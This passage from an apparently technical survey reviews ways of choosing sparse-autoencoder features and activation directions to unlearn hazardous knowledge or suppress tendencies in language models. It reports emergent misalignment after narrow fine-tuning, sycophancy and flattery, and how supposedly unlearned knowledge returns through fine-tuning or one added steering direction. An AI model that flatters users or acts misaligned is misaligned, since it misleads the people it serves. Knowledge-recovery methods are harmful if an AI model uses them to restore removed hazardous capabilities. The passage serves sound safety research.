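The construction does not guarantee that the second subspace is orthogonal to the first, although the paper describes it that way. Decoder directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, and orthonormalising each group separately does not make the groups orthogonal to each other. The paper reports using 1,024 features. If each subspace has 1,024 dimensions in a 2,304-dimensional space, and the two are unrelated, a vector in one has on average 44% of its squared length in the other.

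To choose a layer, Wang and colleagues added multiples of selected decoder directions at six depths of a 26-layer model and measured the drop in accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Layer 3 gave the largest drop, and deeper layers gave progressively smaller ones. They did not measure side effects in this comparison, so layer 3 may partly have won because a push there disrupts everything that follows. The results for steering at layer 3 with a single feature point that way:

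| | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| Steering with one feature | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

SSPU forgot slightly more than RMU and did better on two of the three tests of general ability. When the questions were disguised as role-play, fiction or hypotheticals, accuracy was at most 25% with SSPU and 33% to 42% with a weaker version of the steering. This is evidence that the forgetting extends beyond one question format, but the paper does not include a relearning test.

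*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) first takes the features whose number of active tokens on the forget set most exceeds their number on the retain set, then keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the forget set. It then trains a LoRA adapter to lower these features' activations on the forget set. A second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to the original, and a third uses 20 harmless sentences about the subject to keep the model's writing coherent.

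On Llama-3.1-8B, the biology results were:

| | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU and preserved much more of the related knowledge. Its advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, where CRISP again removed more on Llama but RMU preserved slightly more computer science and general knowledge.

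A lower feature activation does not prove that the model has lost the concept. The gradient of a feature's activation points along its encoder direction, so training tends to move activations against that direction instead of subtracting the decoder direction. In our two-feature example, moving the tendency's activation (2.4, 3.2) against (0, 1.25) until the feature is inactive leaves (2.4, 0). The SAE now encodes this as weak grammar, but the horizontal part of the tendency remains. Training a real model cannot move each activation so freely, and the other losses also affect the result. Ashuach and colleagues do not report a relearning test either, and they leave open whether the concept could be deliberately extracted.

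Their selection also included some surprising features. On Gemma, a feature labeled as being about flowers was also active on viral replication, and one labeled as being about financial crises was also active on poisoning and terrorism. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes a gentler way to treat such mixed features, which strongly suppresses an activation only if its value is typical of the unwanted concept and of no other.

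### One concept in several features

The sparsity penalty can also divide a concept across several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption. In splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones that are rarely active together. In absorption, the broad feature remains but stops activating on inputs where a narrower one activates instead.

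Suppose flattery and poetry lie along orthogonal unit directions w₁ and w₂, and poetry appears only in flattering answers. Flattery about a poem then gives the activation w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one feature for each direction has a total activation of 2 on this text. If the second feature's decoder direction is instead (w₁ + w₂)/√2, that feature can reconstruct the activation equally well alone, with an activation of about 1.4. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours absorption, where the general flattery feature doesn't activate on poems. Clamping the general feature would then leave flattery about poems unchanged.

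Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B where a feature for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short". A feature for that particular word supplied the first-letter information instead. For first-letter spelling, average absorption rates reached about 35% in some SAEs and rose with dictionary size. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only one simple task, so the rate for a tendency such as flattery could be quite different.

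Splitting also changes the selection problem. Suppose our flattery feature splits into four, one for each subject, and each is active on 12.5% of forget tokens and 0.5% of retain tokens. All four pass the 1% cut-off that excluded the broad feature. Each has a forget mean square of 2, so all four rank above politics. But with K = 2, we would suppress only half of the flattery. A larger dictionary therefore needs a larger K, and features that look redundant in the ranking may each be necessary.

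Even a very large dictionary may not learn natural units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger SAEs may combine concepts into narrower features to improve sparsity, instead of only adding concepts that smaller SAEs lack. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one feature over several, meant to reduce both splitting and absorption.

### What reconstruction leaves out

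An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so replacing h with an edited reconstruction adds error to every token. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) found that this made its models worse on harmless text even with no features removed. Subtracting the selected features from the original activation, as in the clamping formula above, avoids this error but leaves the unreconstructed part in place, including anything harmful in it.

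That part can be large. Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to SAEs of different sizes at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of n features is

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% unexplained variance for 16,384 features and 25% for 131,072. If the fit holds beyond the sizes measured, about 19% would remain unexplained no matter how large the dictionary became. The unexplained variance is not necessarily important to the model's behaviour, but the selection procedure does not examine it.

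What an SAE learns also depends on how much each concept contributes to the activations. Zehavi and colleagues write the reconstruction loss, for uncorrelated concepts, as

Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is concept j's mean squared size and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. In the four-feature table, Eⱼ on the forget set is 8 for flattery and 0.2 for the single fact, so capturing flattery improves the reconstruction 40 times as much. A standard SAE is thus more likely to have a feature for a common tendency than for a narrow fact. For tendencies, the greater danger is that the selection rule will discard the feature.

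Zehavi and colleagues address the narrow targets with SCALPEL, a contrastive SAE. They first paraphrase the facts about each author to be forgotten, using 16 templates and back-translation through three languages. An extra loss then trains the SAE to produce similar feature activations for tokens about the same author and different ones for tokens from the retain set. The SAE has separate blocks for shared and target-specific features, and only features in the target-specific block can be suppressed.

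SCALPEL scores each feature by dividing its average contribution on the target by its average contribution on harmless text. For the five best features per author, the score averaged 1.9 with a standard SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive loss added, and 24.5 with both the contrastive loss and the two blocks. On average, a feature with a score of 24.5 changes harmless activations 4% as much as it changes the target's, compared with 53% for a score of 1.9. On TOFU, across three models with one to two billion parameters, SCALPEL preserved more general ability than a standard SAE at the same level of forgetting, and was competitive with RMU and Gradient Difference.

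However, each new forget request may require training another SAE, which would remove the main convenience of using one. SCALPEL also leaves the weights unchanged, and Zehavi and colleagues tested it only on TOFU's newly inserted facts.

### Dictionary size and training data

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested whether larger dictionaries make suppression more precise. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer of four models, then weakened the 50 to 500 features with the largest difference in mean activation between the forget and retain sets. Their measure of selectivity is the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set, averaged over layers:

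| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 16K | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 64K | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models a lot but did not help the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps when it separates the features active on one set from those active on the other. Among the 2,048 features with the largest differences, the overlap between those active on each set fell from 90% to 47% in GPT-2 Large and rose from 89% to nearly 100% in GPT-2 Small. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its overlap rose between the 4K and 16K dictionaries while its selectivity improved.

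The measure is a ratio, so it can be high even when the model has forgotten little. Also, suppressing 500 features suppresses 12% of the features in the smallest dictionary but less than 1% in the largest, so part of the gain may come from a narrower edit. Selectivity varied considerably between layers, with no pattern that held across models, which is a reason not to treat SSPU's choice of layer 3 as a general rule.

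The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data and on chance. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained with different random seeds or settings often learn different features. More data helps, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction and similar measures level off well before the features become reproducible. An SAE can therefore score well on these measures even if another training run would produce different features to choose from. According to work covered by Shi and colleagues, features that change between runs often lie in a subspace that recurs. Suppressing a group of related features may therefore be more reliable than suppressing one.

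The mismatch could be worse for tendencies that a model acquires in chat training. DSG and SSPU both applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to its chat version. This worked for hazardous knowledge, which the base model had presumably already learned. If flattery develops mainly during chat training, an SAE trained on the base model may have no flattery feature for a scoring rule to select.

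## Choosing directions by inspection and by their effect

Most of the rules so far for choosing SAE features rank a feature by when it is active. But a feature can be active on harmful text without helping to produce it. Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics computed from activations and outputs on ordinary text cannot in general determine the effect of an edit, because the edit may change activations in a way that ordinary text never does.

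In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test had selected 39 features for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd feature to zero raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked feature did.

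### Reading the texts that activate a direction

One remedy is to find out what each direction represents before removing it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, has four steps:

1. Collect candidate directions. These are either principal components of the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, or decoder directions from an SAE.
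2. Find the texts that activate each candidate most strongly.
3. Have a person or a language model read these texts and mark the directions that represent something unwanted.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting the marked directions out of its activations throughout training.

The best-known of CAFT's three test tasks is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The other two tasks are multiple-choice problems in which a misleading cue predicts the right answer during training but not afterwards.

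Principal components of the differences show what fine-tuning changed, and there are few enough to inspect individually, but they require a first round of fine-tuning and can mix the unwanted concept with the task. SAE features tend to be narrower and easier to label, but there are thousands of them, and the dictionary may not contain one for the unwanted concept.

Projecting out a direction v removes it from the activations that later layers receive and from the gradients passed back to earlier layers. CAFT does this only during training, so its lasting effect is closer to filtering the update than to erasing v. Once training ends, the model can use v much as it did before. CAFT can therefore prevent a model from learning a behaviour, but it does not remove one that the model already has.

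*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested projection in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both during fine-tuning and afterward. Nadaf found the directions by having the model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. Projecting them out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the misaligned disposition out of the fine-tuned weights failed.

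A drawback of the successful projection was that it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. That behaviour was itself bad advice, and the same judge's alignment ratings determined both scores, so this experiment cannot show whether the projection would still let the model learn a harmless skill.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that projection removes too much, since the model may need the direction for its task. Their method, GRASP, needs no labels. It fine-tunes the model once and takes the top singular vectors u and v of each weight update. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing the part of each gradient along u ⊗ v. GRASP eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code while keeping 98% of the task performance, and it reduced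 the misalignment caused by bad medical advice about fivefold.

Nadaf also tried projecting his directions out of the weight gradient, but the misalignment rate only fell from 26.7% to 26.6%. This is probably because his directions came from activations, while GRASP's came from the weight update. When Nadaf carried his directions over to the weights, they overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance.

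GRASP assumes that the feature shared by all the training examples is the harmful one, whereas CIR and RepSelect assume it is harmless. Keeping this feature out of the update works for GRASP because GRASP is meant to stop the feature from growing stronger, not to weaken it.

Inspection can also happen before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a training set, and a user marks the concepts the model should not learn. The method can then filter the data, lower the reward for a marked concept, ask for the concept in the training prompt, or add its direction to the activations during training. In tests with traits planted in the data, such as overconfidence, filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits than the other three interventions.

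### Estimating the effect of a direction

The most direct way to select by effect is to ablate each candidate in turn and record how the model's behaviour changes on the forget and retain sets. This takes a separate run for every candidate, but a gradient can estimate all the effects together. Let F be a score for the unwanted behaviour. For a tendency, we could follow Nadaf and use the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one. If feature i has activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, setting it to zero changes the score by approximately

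−aᵢ (dᵢ·∇F)

where ∇F is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's activation. One forward and one backward pass per text give the estimate for every feature at that point in the network.

Here are three candidates for unlearning flattery. The retain column gives the rise in loss on harmless text when we actually ablate each feature.

| Feature | Activation on flattering text | Gradient along the feature | Estimated change in flattery score | Rise in retain loss |
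|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shares their own writing | 8 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.02 |
| Fluent, friendly prose | 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Praise | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0.02 |

The first feature has the highest activation, but it mostly detects a situation in which flattery is likely. Ablating the prose feature reduces flattery most, but does 25 times as much damage as ablating the praise feature. If we allow the retain loss to rise by at most 0.1, the praise feature is the best choice, although it has the lowest activation of the three.

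We have to multiply activation by gradient for each text before averaging. Suppose a feature is active on one text in ten, where its activation is 10 and its gradient is 1, and both are zero on the other nine. The average product is 1, but the product of the two averages is only 0.1. When we measure damage, increases in the loss on some texts can cancel decreases on others, so a small average change does not mean that the edit is harmless.

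Guo and colleagues tested the estimate on four pairs of models and SAEs. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe on the activations was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because it used only the last token, which left out features active earlier in the prompt. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficients.

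The gradient estimate is less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues moved activations by five times a feature's highest recorded value, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most features. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had earlier found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27) for connections between parts of a model. The gradient can also be zero at the original activation even though a larger change would have an effect. *SAGE* (2024) describes a common remedy, integrated gradients, which uses gradients from several points between the original activation and the edited one. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist features and then ablate the features on the list.

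### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. For each feature, they use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the rise in

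(1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among the model's predictions, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of its tokens nearly certain.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers had mostly output features, while features in the middle layers scored low on both. One input feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A label based on the texts that activate this feature would correctly describe those texts but not the feature's effect.

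Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE features had steered poorly, and dropped features with low output scores. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
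| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over the original result, but filtering improved the score over their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, so some of the gain may come from keeping easier concepts.

The output score suits concepts with a characteristic vocabulary. It may miss a tendency such as flattery, which can take many forms and need not make particular words more likely. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a more general filter. It takes the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between task prompts and neutral ones, then discards those that barely change the output probabilities when clamped. This removes features that only detect the task, but it can keep features that change the output in ways unrelated to the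 target.

### Screening features by the behaviour they produce

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) test candidates by their effect on the unwanted behaviour. They start with the 500 SAE features whose activations shift most when fine-tuning makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned. They steer the original model in the direction of each feature's shift to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned model in the opposite direction to see whether it recovers. For the most promising features, they find the strongest steering that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 features with the largest effects at that strength.

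They then fine-tune the original model again with a penalty that applies only when one of these features moves beyond its original activation in the harmful direction. When they trained the model to give bad financial advice, it still learned to do so, but a moderate penalty lowered misalignment on other questions from 40% to 21% with almost no extra incoherence. A much stronger penalty lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

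Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest activation shifts reduced it only partly. This is good evidence for selecting by effect, because the candidates came from the same SAE and the training was otherwise the same. However, the method, like CAFT, prevents a behaviour from developing, so these results do not show that targeting the same features would be enough to remove a behaviour the model has already learned.

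### Amplifying and suppressing sycophancy

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, compared amplifying and suppressing a single sycophancy feature in each of three Qwen3.5 base models. They selected the feature whose activation differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to 1,400 requests, then tested its effect. In the 2-billion-parameter model, amplifying it turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic. Suppressing it by the same amount turned only 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent.

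The asymmetry makes sense if the model has several ways of flattering people, any one of which is enough. But the two percentages come from different prompts. Half of the requests ended by asking the model to take the user's side, and these were probably more common in the sycophantic group, which would make suppression harder. Either way, how strongly a feature can cause a behaviour is a poor estimate of how much of that behaviour we can remove by suppressing the feature.

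The researchers also added the feature's direction to the activations while fine-tuning the models on sycophantic answers, then removed it for testing. In the largest model, this lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points, or 62%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if fitting the training answers requires a contribution of 10 along the direction and the added vector supplies 5, the weights need to learn only the other 5. Subtracting the direction during training made the models more sycophantic. Nadaf cites a similar result, in which steering a model away from a harmful persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Subtracting a direction during training is therefore not a stronger version of projecting it out.

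The effect was not always specific to the chosen feature, since adding random directions at high strength reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much or more. Reducing sycophancy also did not reliably make the models refuse harmful requests. Refusals rose by only 1.7 points in the largest model and fell by 7.1 points in the smallest. But when the requests came with pressure to comply, the largest model regained about 95% of the refusals it had lost through ordinary fine-tuning. Finding out whether a model has become safer therefore requires measuring safety itself, not just the trait expected to influence it.

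### Backup routes and cost

Testing one direction at a time can miss directions that substitute for each other. Suppose two features each have an activation of 4, and the amount of flattery is their sum, capped at 4. Ablating either one leaves the flattery at 4, and the gradient is zero for both because their sum is above the cap. The flattery falls to 0 only when both are ablated.

Training can also create new ways for the model to become misaligned. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for more epochs, misalignment returned despite the penalty, even when they froze all the layers after the penalised one. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate lower. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer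 about equally well, which is another reason to suppress related features together. In BLOCK-EM, however, penalising more features generally reduced misalignment further but eventually made the model worse at the task it was being trained on.

Measuring behaviour also takes a lot of compute. At one answer per prompt, BLOCK-EM's first round of steering on its 44 test prompts requires 44,000 answers, and testing 80 shortlisted features at 15 strengths requires about 106,000 more. Testing all 131,072 features that thoroughly would require 173 million answers. Gradients take much less compute, but they need a differentiable score, and a judge's rating of a written answer isn't differentiable.

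Interpreting candidate directions also takes work, and it has to be repeated for each model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares CAFT with stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears. CAFT offered a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but stopping early preserved 93% of task learning on average and didn't require anyone to interpret directions.

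## Testing whether the right directions were chosen

Removing badly chosen directions can still lower a benchmark score, so a low score is weak evidence that the directions were the right ones. It makes sense to start with controls, because a selection that does no better than random directions isn't worth testing further.

### Random directions and other controls

Suppose we suppress 64 directions and the model forgets. The cause could be our choice of directions, or it could be suppressing any 64 directions while training on the forget set. To distinguish these, we repeat the run with 64 random directions and change nothing else. If the directions came from an SAE, we should also try 64 random features from the same dictionary, since suppressing decoder directions may affect the model more than suppressing arbitrary ones, even when the features are picked without scoring. For principal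 components, the natural control is an equal number of components from another part of the ranking.

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim ran both random controls on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. This is a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At each of three layers, they selected the 64 SAE features whose mean squared activation on cybersecurity texts most exceeded that on Wikipedia text. They then trained a LoRA adapter to shrink the activations along those features' decoder directions, with other loss terms to preserve general ability. A coefficient λ sets the strength of the suppression. These are the accuracies at λ = 0.2:

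| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected features caused the most forgetting and the most damage. Suppressing random directions caused two-thirds as much forgetting, probably because every version was trained on cybersecurity text. Training with only the preserving terms changed almost nothing, so the suppression caused the drop.

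Much of that drop was a failure to answer. When Seo and Kim had the models write answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, 91% of the responses were empty with the selected features and 90% with random directions, compared with none for the original model. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't detect this because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. With the selected features, the median combined probability of those letters fell from 98% to 0.2%. On 24 questions, the model was scored as correct even though its written response was empty.

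At a lower strength, λ = 0.025, selected features reduced cybersecurity accuracy more than random features did, but not more than random directions. In runs with three training seeds, accuracy was 41.2% with selected features, 42.5% with random features and 41.1% with random directions. The selected directions also contained 1.5 to 1.8 times as much of the activations' squared length as random ones, so the same λ penalised them more strongly. After Seo and Kim rescaled the penalty to correct for this, accuracy with random directions was 40.5%, with slightly lower MMLU. In a separate run with a newly trained SAE, accuracy was lower with selected features (40.2%) than with rescaled random directions (42.6%), and MMLU was nearly equal. But that run used one seed, the researchers had already seen results on these benchmarks, and fewer of the written answers were valid.

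One cause of the weak results may be a mismatch between the selection score and the edit. Suppose forget activations have a value of 1 along a feature's direction and retain activations have a value of −2. The feature is active only on the forget set, because ReLU turns the negative value into zero. But the edit shrinks the squared value, which is 1 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set, so it acts more strongly on harmless text. Seo and Kim measured this reversal in the early and middle stages of generation. A selection score should measure the quantity the edit changes.

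The best-scoring features differed between early and late stages of generation, so they also tried suppressing different features at each stage. As a control, they assigned each stage's features to another stage. Correct matching lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 0.7 points more than this mismatched control (95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher), so matching features to stages had no clear benefit.

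### Stopping at the same damage

Almost any edit forgets more when we make it stronger, so a comparison at unequal damage can favour whichever method we pushed harder. The audit's own results at several strengths illustrate this. The table gives cybersecurity accuracy, with MMLU in brackets:

| λ for selected and random directions | Selected | Random | Apparent advantage of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
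| 0.2 and 0.05 | 26.8% (60.3%) | 36.6% (63.4%) | 9.8 points |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 26.8% (60.3%) | 32.4% (62.2%) | 5.5 points |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 34.2% (62.7%) | 35.4% (62.7%) | 1.2 points |
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 34.2% (62.7%) | 32.4% (62.2%) | −1.8 points |

Only the third row compares the methods at equal damage, and its 95% interval includes zero. The same λ does different amounts of damage with different directions, so using the same setting isn't enough. Seo and Kim found the matching pair only after looking at the test results. They had planned to choose strengths that lowered MMLU by two points on separate validation questions, but with five strengths to choose from, the closest settings still differed by 1.5 points on those questions and by 3.0 on the test. It is better to search for the strength that reaches a fixed damage limit, or to stop each run at that limit.

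The limit also needs a sensitive measure. Sondej and colleagues chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the loss because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning.

Stopping at equal forgetting is also reasonable for measuring how much knowledge returns, but researchers should then report the damage alongside the result. In the cybersecurity runs by Xiao and colleagues, MLP breaking raised the WikiText loss by 13%, while the version with CIR raised it by 0.1%. That gap may explain part of the difference in relearning.

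A limit measured on general text can also miss damage to knowledge close to the target. In the audit, at λ = 0.2, removing the selected features lowered accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions to 40.4%, while removing random directions left it at 46.1%. Overall MMLU accuracy differed by less than two points between the two.

### Relearning facts other than those scored

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the relearning test that Xiao and colleagues used. It divides the forget set into T, the facts for fine-tuning, and V, the facts for scoring. Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then removal means

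I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells us about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has lost that fact, its weights should be no different from what they would have been had the year been 1949.

They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and Gradient Difference, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Each method could lower retain accuracy by up to 5%. They summarised the outcome as

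recovery rate = V accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / V accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods. Sondej and Yang think the 5% allowance explains this, because forgetting in their own runs stopped being durable at much lower levels of damage.

Guessing alone keeps the recovery rate above zero, which can make recovery look larger than it is. In Xiao and colleagues' best cybersecurity result with MCU, accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, against 57.6% for the original model, a ratio of 55%. If we subtract the 25% accuracy expected from guessing from both numbers, the ratio falls to 20%.

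The test can also miss knowledge. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, restoring the facts in T might not restore those in V. Deeb and Roger tried a difficult case by teaching a model made-up birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of the birthdays using only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on those in the retain set stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the test could detect even fairly selective hiding.

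The opposite error is to mistake new learning for recovery. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) found that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. A good check is to fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with the birthdays, and the model's accuracy never exceeded 31.2%. When retraining is feasible, the best reference is a model trained without the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues) made this comparison with image classifiers. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set from about 50% to nearly 100%, but a retrained model stayed at 50%. The regained accuracy must have come from information still in the unlearned weights.

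Fine-tuning can also repair general damage. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. With RMU, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5% while MMLU fell slightly, which suggests that the model had retained the knowledge. With Gradient Difference, it rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but MMLU also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Gradient Difference had damaged the model's general abilities, so the low biology score was weak evidence of which knowledge the method had targeted.

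In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether brief fine-tuning reverses it and whether retained abilities collapse with it. The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, and they found only one case that seemed to qualify. In a more typical case, gradient ascent with a penalty on the retain set lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and relearning raised it to about 77%. They fine-tuned on the forget set itself, so the recovery shows how easily the knowledge can be restored but doesn't show that it was still in the model after unlearning.

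Xu and colleagues also compare activations before and after unlearning. They measure how far the top principal directions rotate, how far the mean moves, and whether texts that had similar activations still do. If accuracy collapses but these measures barely change, the knowledge may still be intact, with a small edit near the output suppressing it. However, an edit that precisely removes the concept should also leave most of the representation unchanged, so these measures can't replace a relearning test.

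### Other wordings and other languages

The directions we choose may encode a phrasing or a question format instead of a fact, so the test should use different wording from the forget set. Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions. Gradient Difference did best when the forget set, the fine-tuning and the test all used the multiple-choice format, which gives us reason to distrust results from a single format.

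After unlearning, a model may fail to recall an answer but still recognise it. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that lowered the model's score for the next token of a harmful fact. This largely stopped the model from producing the answer, but it could still pick the answer out from four options. Losses that act on internal activations prevented both.

Free generation can reveal errors in either direction. RepSelect reduced the share of correct words when models wrote their own answers, while the audit's written responses revealed a collapse. Apparent recovery needs the same check. In the experiments with six unlearned models, only 40% to 47% of the answers that became correct came with reasoning that supported them. Even among answers that had been correct throughout, the figure was only 60% to 63%, so part of the problem was damage to the models. These percentages come from small samples.

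Transfer between languages is a harder test. Sondej and Yang found that the English update for the fact about Paris overlapped by about half with the German and Spanish updates, but only slightly with the Russian and Portuguese ones. However, they compared gradients for only one fact in a small model and did no unlearning.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, carried out the unlearning. They translated TOFU into four languages, taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it forget some of them in the same or another language, and asked about them again. A second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, so a reworded answer still counted as remembered. The scores below are for questions in the language of teaching:

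| Language of facts and questions | Before unlearning | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of the model's knowledge in German and Turkish but little or none in Russian and Chinese. Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, while Russian is related but uses a different one, so the alphabet seems to matter more here than the language family. A test in only one other language could therefore look reassuring or alarming depending on the language chosen. We also need to check that the model could state the facts in the test language before unlearning. After being trained on the facts in English, the model scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages, so there was little to remove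 in those languages.

When Xiang and colleagues trained models to prefer answers such as "I don't know", the training mostly changed the later layers, and adding a single direction to the activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. Recovery may differ for methods that select directions in earlier layers, and the results for CIR and RepSelect do not include this recovery test.

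### Flaws in the benchmark

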